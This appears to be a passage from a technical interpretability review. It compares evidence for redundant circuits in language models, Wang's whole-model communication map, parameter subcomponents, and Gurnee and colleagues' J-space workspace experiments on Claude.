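The IOI subgraphs are more safely described as evidence for multiple sets of connections than for multiple circuits, because they share a core and neither A nor B still works when the other is removed. Queloz and Beckmann treat them as the clearest evidence for several circuits, but this assumes that a subgraph that can do the task alone also does it in the intact model. The safer description also fits the copying circuits, which have interchangeable edges around a stable core. Yavuz's disjoint subsets are even weaker evidence for several circuits, because they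 consist of individual neurons whose effects add up, and nobody has shown that any two of those neurons represent the same concept.

The existence of several connections also doesn't show that they supply equivalent information, because Chen and colleagues compared only how each subgraph ranked two names. Circuits found under such a narrow criterion can overlap much less than circuits that meet a stricter one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, repeatedly on IOI with two training objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 0.064 when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

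Chen and colleagues think the stricter objective makes the search look more stable than it is because it keeps edges unrelated to IOI. That may partly explain the result, but the result also means that many of the low-overlap circuits matched only in how they ranked two names, and would have differed if the comparison had included the rest of the output.

Bayat Makou and colleagues came closer to testing an interface. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one copying prompt with that of a prompt from another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Later layers can therefore use the signal in the same way for rare and common words. But the two streams carried different targets and probably came from the same core circuit,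 so the result is evidence of reuse and a common format, not of two circuits supplying equivalent signals.

The necessary comparison would be easy for A and B because they share most of their components. An experimenter could run each subgraph alone on the same sentences and record the inputs to the shared heads. If the inputs match, and swapping them doesn't change how the heads respond, the two sets of edges supply equivalent signals. If the inputs don't match, the subgraphs are equivalent only in the name they predict.

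## Maps of which components write and read across a whole model

Studies of single tasks can't show how common shared supply is, because researchers tend to choose tasks in which they expect to find a clear circuit. A survey of every component avoids this bias, and could measure how many earlier components a typical head reads from and how many later components read from it.

### Scoring every pair

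In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026; not the Kevin Wang who led the IOI study) scored every pair of components in which the first could write to the second. He used Elhage and colleagues' composition score, C, which measures how strongly one component's output matrix feeds into another's input matrix, and applied it to neurons, the embedding and the unembedding as well as to heads. A neuron reads and writes along one direction each, so for two neurons C is the absolute cosine similarity between the first's write direction and the second's read direction.

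Merullo and colleagues had found this score too noisy for whole heads in GPT-2 small. Wang's main improvement is to work out what to expect by chance. If we rotate one component's subspace at random and keep everything else about the pair fixed, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036. The standardised score is

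z = (C² − 1/d) / (standard deviation of C² under random rotation)

Training greatly changes the share of head pairs with a z of 2 or more and the share with a z of −2 or less. In a model with random weights, each share is only about 2%.

| Route into the later head in GPT-2 small | Pairs above chance (z ≥ 2) | Pairs below chance (z ≤ −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
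| Values | 25% | 65% |

A pair below chance has subspaces that are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. Wang found the same mixture of pairs above and below chance in all seven models tested, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, most of the pairs above chance appear within the first 1,000 training steps and most of those below chance appear later, which suggests that training keeps some heads apart as well as connecting others.

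### About five writers per reader

Nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small score above chance, so chance is too weak a standard for deciding which heads are connected. Wang therefore compares each pair with other pairs that use the same route and are the same number of layers apart, and keeps only the outliers. The 1,051 connections that remain, out of 28,512 possible, link 717 pairs of heads.

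Heads in the first layer have no earlier heads to read from, and heads in the last layer have no later heads to write to, which leaves 132 possible readers and 132 possible writers. With 717 links, each reader has on average about 5.4 linked writers, out of 72 possible ones, and each writer has about 5.4 linked readers.

Heads in the first two layers mostly write to many later heads, while those in the middle and late layers mostly read. Distant heads are linked more often than nearby ones: 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart are linked, compared with 6.4% of pairs one layer apart.

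The average also depends on the cut-off. If we counted every pair above chance for keys alone, the average reader would have about 40 writers. Among neurons, 2,066 pairs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, which is about one for every 16 neurons that could write to a later layer. At a cut-off of 0.2 there are 140,927 pairs, or about four per neuron, although chance predicts only 14 in the whole model. The map supports many-to-many connections between heads at any reasonable cut-off, but it doesn't determine how many writers each reader has.

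The map recovers a known connection. Previous-token head 4.11 has the highest score of any head writing to the keys of each of the five main induction heads. Merullo and colleagues missed its connection to induction head 5.5 when they split the heads' matrices into single pieces. The difference fits the suggestion that a record of the previous token needs many directions, because a whole head's score adds up the contributions from all of them.

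### Possible channels and actual signals

The map depends only on the weights, so it is the same whatever text the model reads. Two heads with well-aligned subspaces may exchange nothing in practice, for example if the earlier head's outputs on real text lie in the part of its subspace that the later head doesn't read. Wang acknowledges that the map shows potential connections and that measuring their use requires activations. In a partial check on neurons, the activations of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 had a median correlation of 0.31 in size on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This makes it less likely that the connections are unused, but a correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other.

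Two writers that both use their channels may still supply different signals. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a reader takes in the first two. Writer A can only write along (1, 0, 0), and writer B can only write along (0, 1, 0). Both have the same score with this reader, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, but the reader receives (1, 0) from A and (0, 1) from B, and these could have opposite effects on its output. The roughly five writers linked to an average head could therefore supply five different facts.

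### Removing a community of heads

To test the map causally, Wang divided GPT-2 small's heads into communities with many links inside them. One community of 30 heads contains all five main induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, so the fall in its loss from the original to the copy measures how well it copies. Wang ablated heads by fixing their outputs at an average.

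| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed only 1.9% of the copying, so the community boundary is meaningful. The most interesting result for equivalent supply is that ablating head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together removed 72.9%. If head 4.11 and the other 24 did separate jobs, ablating all 25 should remove about 15%. Apparently, some of the 24 can make up for the loss of head 4.11, and it can make up for the loss of some of them.

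This is good evidence of redundancy, but Wang measured only the model's predictions, so the replacement heads might write the same record of the previous token or help the model copy in another way. The results are harder to interpret in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and in GPT-Neo, random sets of heads did nearly as much damage as the community.

Wang also looked for directions that many components share. The method pools the reading and writing matrices of all the heads with the embedding and unembedding, finds the ten directions they use most, and keeps the two that carry the most information about position relative to tokens. Deleting these two removes 92.3% of GPT-2 small's copying, compared with 0.2% for two random directions.

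But the deletion also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8 to 10 nats in the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models can barely predict text after the deletion. Many components clearly depend on these directions, so the directions are poor candidates for an interface specific to copying.

### Previous-token heads that write in different places

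Head 4.11 has several possible substitutes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that other previous-token heads supply the same signal. The paper splits each weight matrix of a small four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts called parameter subcomponents.

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, like the pieces that Merullo and colleagues used to find channels between heads. However, there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and training selects them by their effect on the model's output. It favours a set of subcomponents that adds up to the original weights, where the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

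The training also requires the model to keep working when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is fully or partly ablated. A second optimisation searches for the combinations that do the most damage, and the training penalises that damage. This is a stricter condition than most circuit searches impose. Researchers tested the IOI and copying circuits in the previous section with one kind of replacement value at a time, and some of those circuits failed when the kind of value changed.

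In the attention layers, a subcomponent typically spans several heads, so a head may not be the right unit for counting the components that supply an input. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues examine attention to the previous token, which is spread over several heads. They found only limited redundancy in what these heads read and little overlap between the subspaces they write to.

This counts against treating heads with the same label as interchangeable sources of input. "Previous-token head" describes only where a head attends, not what it copies or where it writes the result. One such head might write which token came before, while another writes only whether that token was a punctuation mark. An induction head that needs the token's identity could use the first signal but not the second.

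Two heads that write in different subspaces can still be equivalent, because a reader can draw on both subspaces and respond to them in the same way. The vectors a and b in the first section, for example, gave both readers the same numbers despite pointing in different directions. But since heads with the same attention pattern can write in different subspaces, a shared pattern is no evidence of equivalence, and researchers have to show that the readers respond alike. Nobody has compared what head 4.11 and its stand-ins write in GPT-2, and their outputs may differ more or less than those of the heads in this smaller model.

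The same model contains a better candidate for equivalent supply. A query subcomponent in layer 1 is active on some forms of "to be" and interacts with two key subcomponents. With one, it detects "it" followed by one of these forms. Its interaction with the other plays a mostly overlapping role and involves similar value and output subcomponents. The two interactions are therefore similar in both what triggers the attention and what the attention moves, which is much closer to equivalence.

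### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that many parts of a model can read. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took inspiration from global workspace theory, the idea that information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read.

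They began with representations that the model could put into words. For each layer l and each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

direction for the token = the token's row of the unembedding matrix × J

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l changes the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. The direction for "spider" therefore represents a general disposition to output "spider", now or later, even if the model never does.

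A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so sums of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, so it isn't a subspace in the ordinary sense. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations and has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

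### One signal, many readers

Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested one use of an intermediate representation. Gurnee and colleagues tested several uses by replacing France with China across different questions in Sonnet 4.5. They measured how much of the "France" and "China" directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent.

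They repeated this for 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other form. The results show that several readers in the model use the same signal and that the experimenters could predict the effects of changing it, but a success rate of about half is far from universal access.

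Other components read the same information from outside the J-space. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it.

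This matters for the test of equivalent supply, which requires every reader to behave as before. Two circuits might write identical amounts of the "Spanish" direction but differ in what else they write about the language. That difference might affect the components that choose the next Spanish word without affecting those that name an author. An exchange limited to the J-space could establish equivalence only for the components that name an author.

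The weights provide further evidence that many components read from the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP, J-space directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. This may partly reflect how the J-space is defined. The definition selects directions with a large effect on the model's output, and a direction can have such an effect because the next MLP amplifies it. The definition can't explain the whole result, since the same calculation gives a ratio of about one in the early layers. But a large total response could come from a few neurons, so it doesn't by itself measure how many components read a direction. A separate analysis did find that J-space directions connect more broadly to individual neurons than other directions do.

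### Who writes to the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as a format that many circuits both read and write, but their experiments test reading much more directly than writing. The clearest writers are what they call broadcast heads, which copy J-space content from one token position to another. The researchers selected the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers, ranked by how strongly and faithfully each head's weights preserve J-space directions.

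After the broadcast heads were ablated, only 67% of the top 25 tokens in the J-space stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions. In another test, a concept was inserted into the user's message and the model was asked whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the concept in 54% of trials with the broadcast heads intact and in 9% with them ablated. These heads both read and write, but they mostly move content that other components have already computed.

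An experiment on two-hop questions addresses different sources more directly. For each intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues. They then split this average into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
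|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held at its original value | 6% |

The J-space part of the average works even though the clues differed, so different routes to "China" seem to write something in common. But this doesn't show that the individual signals are interchangeable, because averaging removes their differences. Gurnee and colleagues didn't swap the J-space signals between two individual prompts that both implied China.

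The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that later components read the remainder and write the concept into the J-space. If so, at least two groups of components write "China" into the J-space, one when the model first infers it and another later, from a different representation. The experiment doesn't identify the components in either group.

### Outside commentary

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a response by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired much of the work. They say they discussed the findings with one of the paper's researchers while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a published review than to an independent test.

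Much of the discussion is about consciousness. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results neither demonstrate subjective experience in Claude nor rule it out. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on consciousness, and they list several ways the model differs from the brain's supposed workspace. For instance, information passes through the layers once and doesn't circulate, and they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules.

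The more serious limitations for shared supply are technical. The method has one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that no single token names, such as "prompt injection", which appears as two separate words. It also treats the J-space as a list of active concepts and can't show how they are related. For example, a list containing "France" and "China" doesn't show which one the question is about. Two circuits could supply the same list but assign the concepts different roles, and the components that read from the J-space might then give different answers.

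### Comparing the three methods

Of these methods, only the communication map covers every head and neuron in a model, but it counts channels without showing what passes through them. Parameter subcomponents let us compare what heads read and write, and the ablations connect them to real inputs, but so far this evidence comes from one small model. The J-space experiments provide the best causal evidence of many readers, in a much larger model, but they don't identify most of the writers.

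The methods could also be combined. Wang points out that the map can include learned features as well as heads and neurons, because a feature also reads and writes along directions. The map should also be able to include the J-space's "France" direction. Researchers could score every earlier component against that direction to list those that might write along it, then check which ones do so on real text. They would still have to exchange the signals these components write, since a component that writes "France" may also write things that other components depend on.
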